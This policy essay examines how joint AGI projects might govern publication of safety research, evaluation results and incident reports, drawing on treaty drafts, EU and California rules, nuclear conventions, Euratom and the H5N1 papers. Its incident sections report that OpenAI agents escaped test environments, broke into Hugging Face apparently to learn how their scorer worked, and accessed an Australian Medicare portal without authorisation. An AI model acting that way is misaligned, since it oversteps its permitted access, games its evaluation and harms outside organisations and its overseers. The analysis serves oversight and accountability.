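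The risk also varies within a field. Evaluators often try to draw out a model's best performance, because a test that underestimates a dangerous ability is of little use. One way is to tell a language model to think step by step, which has greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers later built this instruction into some of their products. A joint institute that published its full testing method could therefore reveal a way to make models more capable. Publishing tests for false or biased content carries less risk, because these tests require no military or security secrets.

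Bucknall and colleagues studied cooperation, which can be entirely confidential. Publishing findings would mostly remove the danger of sabotage, because a paper gives nobody access to a partner's computers, but it would also reveal them to every rival at once. An institute might therefore publish a bias test that it would be reluctant to run jointly on a secret model, or let a rival's inspectors examine a monitoring device whose design it would never publish.

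A country can also give a rival a safety technique without the two working together. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI safeguard would meet the second condition if its developer could describe it without describing the model it protects.

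The four fields do not include interpretability or training models to be honest, so the study gives no overall assessment of some of the research that a joint safety institute would most want to release. It does mention RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, are more optimistic about sharing. Their report followed a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei who took part as individuals. According to the report, competing companies and nations often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least outside "sensitive intellectual property". It says that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn would often benefit everyone at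 "little to no competitive cost".

The report cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of the mutual interest, but their findings vary more by field than this suggests. The report's priorities include harder tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the first of these as an example of an evaluation that may require sensitive information. A filter is probably easier to share, because a company can use it without learning how anyone else trains a model.

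Casper and Mindermann urge political and company leaders to agree on sharing information, though they present the report as a scientific consensus, not as policy. The exception for intellectual property could become very wide, because AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets and could claim it for nearly any new training method, including one that makes models safer.

### A treaty that controls research

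In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping the most dangerous AI development instead of pooling it. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and the halt could last for decades.

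The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same limit that MAGIC suggests. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. MAGIC's moratorium exempts one laboratory, which would continue the most advanced work. Scher and colleagues propose no such laboratory, though they suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once a globally monitored development project existed.

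Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing power would fail without limits on research. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and soon afterwards anyone could train it without telling the coalition. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

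Article VIII therefore restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the coalition's ability to check compliance. It covers four subjects:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of training superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or of evading the computing limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
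- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and governments could not fund, teach or publish it. Article VIII does not ban publishing controlled research, but does not specify whether the division must finish its review before publication.

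Article VIII would let researchers publish anything outside the restricted subjects without permission. This is more open than MAGIC's rule, under which reviewers would vet every paper from the laboratory. But Article VIII would apply to every university and company in the member countries, while MAGIC's rule would bind only its own staff. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin enforcing Article VIII at home by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

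Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless a government commission decided it was safe to publish. The law applies to private researchers as well as government ones. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, which might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped the case.

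### Whether alignment research is exempt

The draft has no exemption for alignment research. Article VIII expressly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, but does not list alignment. Article IV allows exceptions for "safety evaluations", but only to the limits on training runs, not to the research controls. Those controls would apply to an alignment paper unless its content fell outside the four restricted subjects.

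Much safety research would fall outside the restrictions. For example, studying an existing model's internal computations to detect lying would not improve a training method. RLHF would be harder to classify. Because it let a small model match a far larger one, the division could reasonably conclude that it made capable AI much cheaper to develop. The division might then have classified it as controlled, or even prohibited it.

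A paper on a flaw in the coalition's own safeguards, such as a way to fool the devices that monitor AI chips, would help the coalition repair the flaw but also help a cheat exploit it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly, with large rewards for people who find faults, to make hidden backdoors easier to discover. Under Article VIII, however, the division could restrict a paper on such a flaw for undermining verification. The division would need a procedure for repairing the flaw first and publishing later, but the draft does not include one.

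The computing limits would also affect alignment research that was not itself restricted. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about a week of computing on 16 of the H100 chips common in AI data centres, could use only techniques on an approved list. A researcher with a new way of training models to be honest could try it on small models, but would need to have it added to the list before trying it on a larger one. Models trained before the agreement would remain available for study, but the draft would limit further training on them to 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

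Many alignment researchers would also be monitored. The United States and China could interview people in areas "adjacent" to restricted research, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted ones. Each government would set penalties for violations. A cautious researcher might abandon a useful project near the boundary without asking whether it was allowed.

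### Asking for a review

Researchers and organisations could ask the Research Controls division to clarify the boundaries or change them. This is a more direct route than most plans for joint projects offer, but Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal to an independent body.

Every member state would have a representative in the division, but the United States and China could each veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which the division belongs to. The body's Director-General answers to an Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries. Either country could therefore block a new restriction, or stop the division from taking an alignment method off the restricted list.

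In an emergency, the Director-General could widen the restrictions immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The ordinary procedure is less clear, because Article VIII allows the technical body to change the definitions under Article III, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the provisions that the body can ordinarily propose to change.

A separate process for disputes is open only to governments. If one member complained about another, the second would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the Council could then intervene. MIRI's *Summary* presents this process as one of several alternatives to military conflict. A scientist whose paper was blocked would need a government to take up the case, and few governments would risk a quarrel with the United States or China over one paper.

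The draft allows some release to the public. The technical body could require evaluations of models that members had trained within the limits, and it might normally give governments only a summary of the results. The Director-General could share the details with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The provision specifies who may release the details and on what grounds, which is more than many plans do, but the grounds are narrow. They would not obviously cover a test showing that a widely used model helps people commit fraud.

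### Could the controls stop useful safety work?

Critics could object that the treaty would slow the research needed to end it safely. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when, among other things, the alignment field had a record of solving problems over several years. If the controls kept researchers from testing new methods, the field would take longer to build that record, and the halt would last longer.

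They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argue that the alternatives are worse. If training kept getting cheaper, the coalition would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A new approach to AI that needed little computing power could also defeat the agreement. They hope the restrictions will do negligible harm outside AI, but admit that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Alignment research is part of AI, so limiting the harm outside the field answers only part of the objection.

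Their stronger reply is that a halt might give alignment researchers decades, when they may otherwise have only a few years before someone builds superintelligence. With that much more time, the field could achieve more even if it worked more slowly. In its later stages, the plan would direct the world's effort to alignment and other problems, such as misuse and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues also reject the idea that advanced AI could soon do the alignment research, because early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem quickly.

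The argument from time is persuasive if progress depends mainly on careful thought and on experiments with existing models. It is weaker if researchers need to study more capable systems, and Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability. The halt would prevent anyone from building those systems, so researchers would struggle to show that their methods worked on them. The coalition could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, but it would have to oversee each one.

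Better drafting would remove some of the conflict. The parties could list interpretability work on existing models and studies of how safeguards fail as permitted research, alongside drug discovery. They could also promise researchers an answer within, say, 30 days. Neither change would settle the status of a method like RLHF, but with both, researchers would give up fewer harmless projects out of caution.

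### A prevention treaty among middle powers

Another plan would have middle powers agree to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members, and punish dangerous AI research in those countries with measures ranging from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

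This agreement is mainly a way to put pressure on countries that refuse to join. For the rules on AI development, it relies on a separate framework for verifying compliance, and gives Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft as an example. A coalition that adopted only those articles would ban publishing prohibited research, but would lack Article III, which creates the bodies that would classify research, and Article XIII, which lets the Director-General inform the public.

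The middle-power agreement would also need a different deciding body. The MIRI draft gives the final say to the United States and China, which might both be outside the agreement when it took effect. Members would have to choose a vote, a panel of scientists or some other arrangement, and they might disagree about how much their own AI industries should give up.

The trade restrictions could also affect safety research. A free program that detects when an AI agent is disobeying its instructions is AI software, and once someone publishes it, developers in every country can download it. If the export controls covered such programs, the coalition would withhold them from the countries where companies were still building the most dangerous systems. Exempting published safety tools would avoid this, provided somebody checked that the tools did not also make those systems more capable.

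## Evaluation results and incident reports

Most of the publication rules in these plans suit research papers better than evaluation results or incident reports. MAGIC's vetting rule covers research, the AI Safety Project would publicise "insights", and the Centre for Future Generations wants public safety assessments but doesn't specify what they must contain. A joint AGI project would need separate rules for evaluation results and incident reports, because releasing them carries different risks from publishing research.

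A dangerous-capability score measures how well a model can do something harmful, so rivals can use it to judge how far the laboratory has progressed. A rival government might respond by spending more on its own models.

An incident report is dangerous mainly while the weakness it exposes remains unrepaired, whereas an evaluation score can stay sensitive until rivals have caught up. The report may also embarrass a member state, for example by showing that a ministry ignored a warning. Officials can easily describe such embarrassment as a security concern, though it is not a good reason for secrecy.

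### Four levels of detail

A project can release a finding at four levels of detail. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Evaluation result | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Testers examined the model's hacking ability in March | A model entered an outside system without permission in March |
| Conclusion | It broke into three of ten simulated networks | It read internal files but no personal records, and nobody noticed for a week |
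| Method | The tasks, the tools the model had and the number of attempts | How the model got in and which safeguards failed |
| Full record | Prompts, transcripts and raw scores | Logs, transcripts and staff messages |

The conclusion may be the most sensitive part of an evaluation, since the method may be a benchmark that anyone can download. The conclusion of an incident report is often harmless, but the method could help someone repeat the attack. A rule of publishing conclusions and withholding methods would therefore suit most incidents, but many evaluations would need the opposite rule.

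The project could also publish a less precise conclusion, announcing only whether the model had crossed a threshold that required stronger safeguards, not its score. This would give the public useful information while revealing less to rivals about the pace of progress. However, readers couldn't judge the test from a bare "below the threshold", so outside experts could examine the full record in confidence and publish their opinion of it.

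### Duties to report in Europe and California

Existing rules show that companies can be required to report an incident without being required to publish it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is a binding law for developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

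| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident" involving the company's model | A "critical safety incident", a narrower category |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
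| When the clock starts | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the company discovers the incident |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour warning goes to a suitable authority, such as the police |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that | An amended report, if the company chooses |
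| Confidentiality | Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law |

The first report under the EU code covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how the company is responding. A root cause analysis can follow. Signatories accept that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to send one. The commitment on serious incidents does not require the company or the AI Office to publish anything.

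California offers the public slightly more. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers might learn that there were four incidents of one kind, but not which company's safeguard failed. The office may pass individual reports to other parts of the state government and to the federal government. The legislature justified the exemption from the public records law by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That argument is persuasive while the response is under way, but the exemption has no end date, so it still applies after everyone has repaired the weakness.

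SB 53's definition also leaves out many events that other developers would want to know about. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, such as more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The law includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. For example, an agent that broke into a hospital's computers without harming anyone might not qualify.

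Both sets of rules require more openness about evaluation results. A company that follows the EU code gives the AI Office its full model report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. The company publishes a summary if necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they deploy a new model. If they redact a published document, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows.

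However, these duties to publish apply when a company releases a model, and a joint AGI project might use its most powerful models only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but they send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services confidentially. A closed laboratory under similar rules could therefore keep the public uninformed about the models it considered too dangerous to release.

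A joint project might also be entirely exempt from the rules. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a secrecy clause could override it in a project led by the US government. An international laboratory's founding treaty could exempt it from national reporting laws, as treaties often do for international organisations. The founders would then have to write equivalent duties into the treaty.

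### Nuclear accidents and nuclear lessons

In nuclear safety, governments already separate urgent warnings from detailed lessons. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (available from the Centre for International Law) covers accidents whose radioactive releases could affect safety in another country. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any states that may be physically affected what happened, when and where. The IAEA immediately passes the notice to all the convention's parties, its own member states and relevant international organisations.

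Under the convention, the state must then promptly tell the IAEA and the affected states what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and any protective measures. Other parties learn of the accident automatically but have to ask the IAEA for these details.

The treaty does not require anyone to inform the public. Governments that receive the details can use them "without restriction", which would allow them to publish, unless the notifying state supplied them in confidence. The notifying state, which had the accident and may have the most to hide, does not have to give a reason for confidentiality. Governments can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only after a year, and a state can opt out of this procedure when it joins.

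Countries share the detailed lessons from events at nuclear power plants through a different system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which is run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Only participating countries have access to the individual reports, though the two agencies periodically publish overviews. An event can be worth reporting even if it endangers no one abroad, for example when a valve fails and other plants have the same valve. Operators may also be franker about their mistakes if journalists cannot read the reports.

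| | 1986 convention | Operating experience system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn other countries of a radioactive release | Help plants avoid one another's failures |
| Speed | Immediate notice, then prompt details | Slower, after analysis |
| Recipients | Affected states, the IAEA, parties and other IAEA members | Participating countries |
| What the public gets | Nothing guaranteed | Periodic overviews |

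A joint AGI project would need both kinds of system, but neither fits AI perfectly. Experts can predict from the wind which countries a radioactive cloud will reach, whereas a weakness in an AI safeguard affects anyone who uses the same safeguard, including companies unknown to the project. Confidential exchange works best when nearly every operator belongs to the system, and a joint AGI project would exclude many developers by design.

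### The Hugging Face reports

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents belonging to OpenAI, and the public learned about them in very different ways.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew by | 20 July | 12 August |
| Public learned of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |
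| Detailed accounts | 29 July (Hugging Face) and 26 August (OpenAI and outside researchers) | Late November, in documents tabled in parliament |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer and discovered three days later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI admitted this publicly the next day. This was quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole affair quiet.

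OpenAI (2026) released its information in stages. The first statement gave preliminary findings, partly to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of". An incident report can therefore disclose capabilities as clearly as a test score, and may be more convincing because it describes a real event. OpenAI had told the maker of an outside software product about a previously unknown flaw in the product, but did not publicly name it until a week later, so the conclusion was published before part of the method.

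On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. According to Forlini, it omitted the exact instructions researchers had given the agents, and it contained no code, unlike the account Hugging Face had published in July. The report did include some facts that reflected badly on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used it to describe how the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

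Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a separate report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reported that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation. They took no payment for the assessment.

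OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which let them work from a large part of the full record, to which the public had no access. In exchange, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, and they opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers could therefore learn whether something important was missing, even if they could not see it.

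The arrangement still gave OpenAI considerable control. Fortune (2026) described criticism of the six-day limit and of OpenAI's decision to restrict the investigation to the attack. A redaction statement covers only what the investigators found and the company removed, so readers can learn little from it about subjects the investigators were not allowed to study. The Decoder reported that, after the July incident, METR also called for companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

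The outside researchers also corrected part of OpenAI's first account, which in July described the agents as looking for the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. A developer trying to prevent a repeat would need to know this, since hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack. A rule that encouraged early publication would therefore also need to require later corrections.

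### The Medicare disclosure

In the second case, OpenAI disclosed an incident without being forced to by an outside organisation. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later.

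OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that the response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as having learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

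The EU code's deadlines would have encouraged the same behaviour. They did not cover Australia, but if a similar code had applied there and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, by about 17 August. The breach might not have counted as serious, because Services Australia at first rated its impact as "low". It might not have been reportable under SB 53 either, since it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage.

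The government's handling of the report added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address that the public uses to report security problems, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, eventually announced the breach and criticised OpenAI for taking so long to notify his government.

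Meanwhile, officials had discussed how to control the news. On 18 September, one of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI might publish the incident, because the company had reportedly promised to disclose some cases within six business days and others within twelve. The agency's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The minister's briefing mentioned media considerations as well as the technical response.

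Some of this caution was reasonable, because staff were still checking the logs and OpenAI's agents had visited other Australian government websites that might have had weaknesses. But the portal was already offline, so a short public statement would have put it at little risk. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach, and an agency facing that question has a reason to prefer a later announcement.

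OpenAI therefore chose when to tell the government, which then chose when to tell the public. Of the 43 days between 12 August and Albanese's announcement, 29 passed before the government found out and 14 passed after. Australians did not get the detailed timeline until late November, after Senator Fatima Payman had requested the documents. OpenAI's own review is much wider, and the company has told more than 100 affected organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Most of them may have good reasons not to announce what they were told.

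Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. This requirement would probably have shortened the first delay, but it would not have affected the second unless it also covered publication.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not described any way for the public to learn what they report. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements from late September. The White House referred to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". Neither description defines an incident or mentions publication.

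InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House had given no starting date for the US-China channel on AI incidents and that it was unclear what information each side would provide. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that either side could use the channel to promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the two countries were still developing the channel.

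Experts disagree about what the planned US-China AI incident channel might cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The Medicare breach might have met Triolo's threshold if it had happened in China, but probably not Chan's.

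Triolo added that both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents, since neither can pass on a warning it has not received. He also thought that whether the channel survived would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. This is a good reason to keep the messages themselves confidential. If every warning became public, a government might hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model, and the other side would lose time it needed to respond. The two governments could still publish how many warnings they had exchanged in a year, or release a joint account once the danger had passed, but neither has said yet that it will.

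### What a joint project's rule would have to specify

The founders of a joint AGI project would have to define which events its staff must report, and the definition should include near misses and incidents that never leave the laboratory. A threshold based on deaths or financial damage would miss many of these events. Hugging Face could announce its own breach, but if a model disabled its monitoring inside a sealed facility, there would be no outside victim to report it.

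Reporting and publication would need separate deadlines. The reporting deadline could start running as soon as staff reasonably suspected a serious incident, so that an unfinished investigation would not excuse a delay. The report would go to a contact point staffed day and night, which the nuclear convention requires of its parties. The publication deadline could allow time for repairs but would need an upper limit, because some weaknesses take years to repair. For example, the project might announce within a week that an incident had occurred, publish its conclusions within 30 days, and publish the method after the repair or after six months, whichever came first. If the method would still be dangerous after six months, the project would have to publish its reason for keeping it secret and set a date to reconsider.

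The duty to publish evaluation results could begin when the laboratory starts using a model internally, since the model may never be released. The founders would have to decide how precise published scores should be and how long the project could delay them. They might let the project report only whether a model crossed a set threshold on tests for hacking or biological weapons, but require full results for tests of honesty or bias, which usually reveal less that is sensitive. In either case, independent evaluators would need access to the full record, and the project should not be able to choose which weeks or models they examine.

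The rule would also have to limit the reasons for withholding a report. The project could withhold one that described an unrepaired weakness or would help someone build a more powerful model, but not to avoid embarrassment or lost sales. The project could copy California by explaining each redaction, and investigators could add their own statement about whether anything important was missing.

The "mutual agreement" that the Australian official requested gives each side a veto when the parties are one company and one government. In a project with ten member states, the same condition would let any one of them suppress an account of its own failure. The founders could give the affected state a few days to protect its systems and comment on the draft, without letting it block publication. They would still need to appoint someone outside that government to judge whether a request for more time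 was genuine.

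## Who decides when a finding is about both safety and capabilities

Deadlines and limits on secrecy work only if somebody has the power to apply them. Most findings would not need a ruling, because nobody would object to releasing them. The difficult ones, like RLHF, are useful for both safety and capabilities. One side can be right that publishing such a finding would improve safety while the other is right that it would advance capabilities, so the project needs a way to decide whether to publish.

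A full decision procedure has six parts:

- a deciding body, the person or group that rules on the disputed finding;
- a standard, the test that the body applies;
- a time limit for the ruling;
- a default, which settles the matter if the body does not rule in time;
- an appeal to somebody who did not make the first decision;
- a public record of refusals, which tells outsiders that the project has withheld something and why.

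A time limit is of little use without a default for what happens when it expires. *Article III* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, includes both. It gives an Executive Council 24 hours to reach consensus on certain proposed changes. If the council cannot, it votes, and the changes fail unless a majority of those voting accept them. The article does not concern publication, but drafters could use the same structure for a disputed paper.

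Outsiders need the public record because they can't request a finding they don't know exists. An entry could be short, such as "one alignment paper, withheld on 3 May because it describes a cheaper way to train models, next review in November." A rival would learn little from such entries, but a parliament could see how often the project withheld findings and why.

### Euratom and the most cautious state

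European governments had to settle similar disputes when they pooled nuclear research in the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Articles 24 to 27 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) cover secrecy. Article 24 applies to information from Euratom's own research programme if disclosing it could harm the defence interests of at least one member state.

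The Commission makes the first decision. If it thinks disclosure could cause such harm, it gives the information a provisional security grading and immediately sends it to the member states, which must protect it in the same way. They then have three months to ask the Commission to keep, change or remove the grading. After that, the highest grading requested by any state applies, even if the other 26 wanted to declassify the information.

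The Council, where the member governments vote, can change or remove a grading at any time, but only unanimously, so the state that asked for secrecy can keep it in place for as long as it likes. Article 24 gives the other states no way to test whether that state's defence interests are really at stake. The main check is the Commission's first judgement, because the process starts only if the Commission sees a risk.

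Of the six parts, Euratom has a deciding body, a time limit and a default for cases where states disagree. Article 24 does not specify what happens if none of the states replies, though presumably the provisional grading would stay. Its standard considers only harm to defence, so nobody has to weigh what other people would gain from the information. The four articles give researchers no appeal and do not require a public record.

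The Commission may still pass graded information to joint undertakings, which are bodies that Euratom sets up for particular nuclear projects, and to companies through the government of the country where they operate. A joint AGI project could likewise classify a safety technique and still give it to a power company in a member state, but developers outside the membership would not receive it.

The Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958), which implements Article 24, extends the protection to reports, data, documents and objects related to the classified information. In an AI laboratory, an equally broad rule would cover test transcripts and activity logs, even those harmless on their own.

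Euratom treats silence differently when an inventor wants to patent classified information outside the member states. All the member states must consent, but a state that does not reply within six months counts as having agreed. The same rule would suit safety findings, since officials with no particular concern about a paper may never get round to approving it.

Article 27 also requires compensation when a classification damages a patent applicant. The state that requested the classification is responsible under its national law, and states that raised or extended the grading, or blocked an application abroad, share that responsibility. The European Union's legal database lists the article as still in force. A joint AGI project could adopt the principle, but it would be hard to calculate the amount. An accident that an unpublished paper might have prevented is harder to price than a patent,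 which has a market value.

Euratom's approach suits a secret that belongs mainly to one country, such as a weakness in its submarines. It works less well for a safety finding that matters to everyone who uses a model, because one nervous government could withhold the finding from all of them.

### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. The board advises the government on biological research that has legitimate aims but could be misused. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that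 the unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people it had infected and did not spread between humans.

Experts disagreed even about the death rate from H5N1. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 340 deaths among 577 confirmed cases, or 59%. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate too high because the count missed infected people without symptoms. The board therefore had to weigh a danger without expert agreement on its size, as a panel reviewing AI research often would.

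In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full and recommended removing the details others would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board mainly feared that somebody would use the research as a weapon, and did not think the benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring justified this risk. It was less concerned about accidents in laboratories that copied the work.

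The board had no legal power over the journals, *Science* and *Nature*. However, CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that both held the papers back, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the studies, agreed with the recommendation. An advisory body can therefore be effective if those who control publication follow its advice. A closed laboratory might have no independent editors, and its director could ignore the advice without anyone outside finding out.

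Opinion then moved towards publication. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012. The researchers had presented new data and clarified their results, and they revised both papers. The US government asked the board to reconsider.

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or unless the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them.

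The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They expected the papers to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be censoring useful research.

The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently. They believed that the altered virus spread through the air and appeared as harmful as the original strain, so the paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term. They doubted that health officials could use the findings soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. The dispute was partly about what the experiments showed, and AI experts could similarly disagree about whether a training method would save a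 rival money.

The board also reversed its position for a practical reason. Board member Ken Berns told *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for sending the removed details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". In December, the board had recommended a compromise that nobody could carry out. In March, the majority and the dissenters agreed that such a mechanism was urgently needed. A joint AGI project that plans to withhold part of a paper should first appoint an office to share that part in confidence.

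The recommendations went to the NIH director and the health secretary (NSABB, 2012), and the secretary agreed with them on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, more than four months after the board first opposed full publication. The delay was a drawback, but the board's change of mind is a good argument for short holds on publication while reviewers gather evidence.

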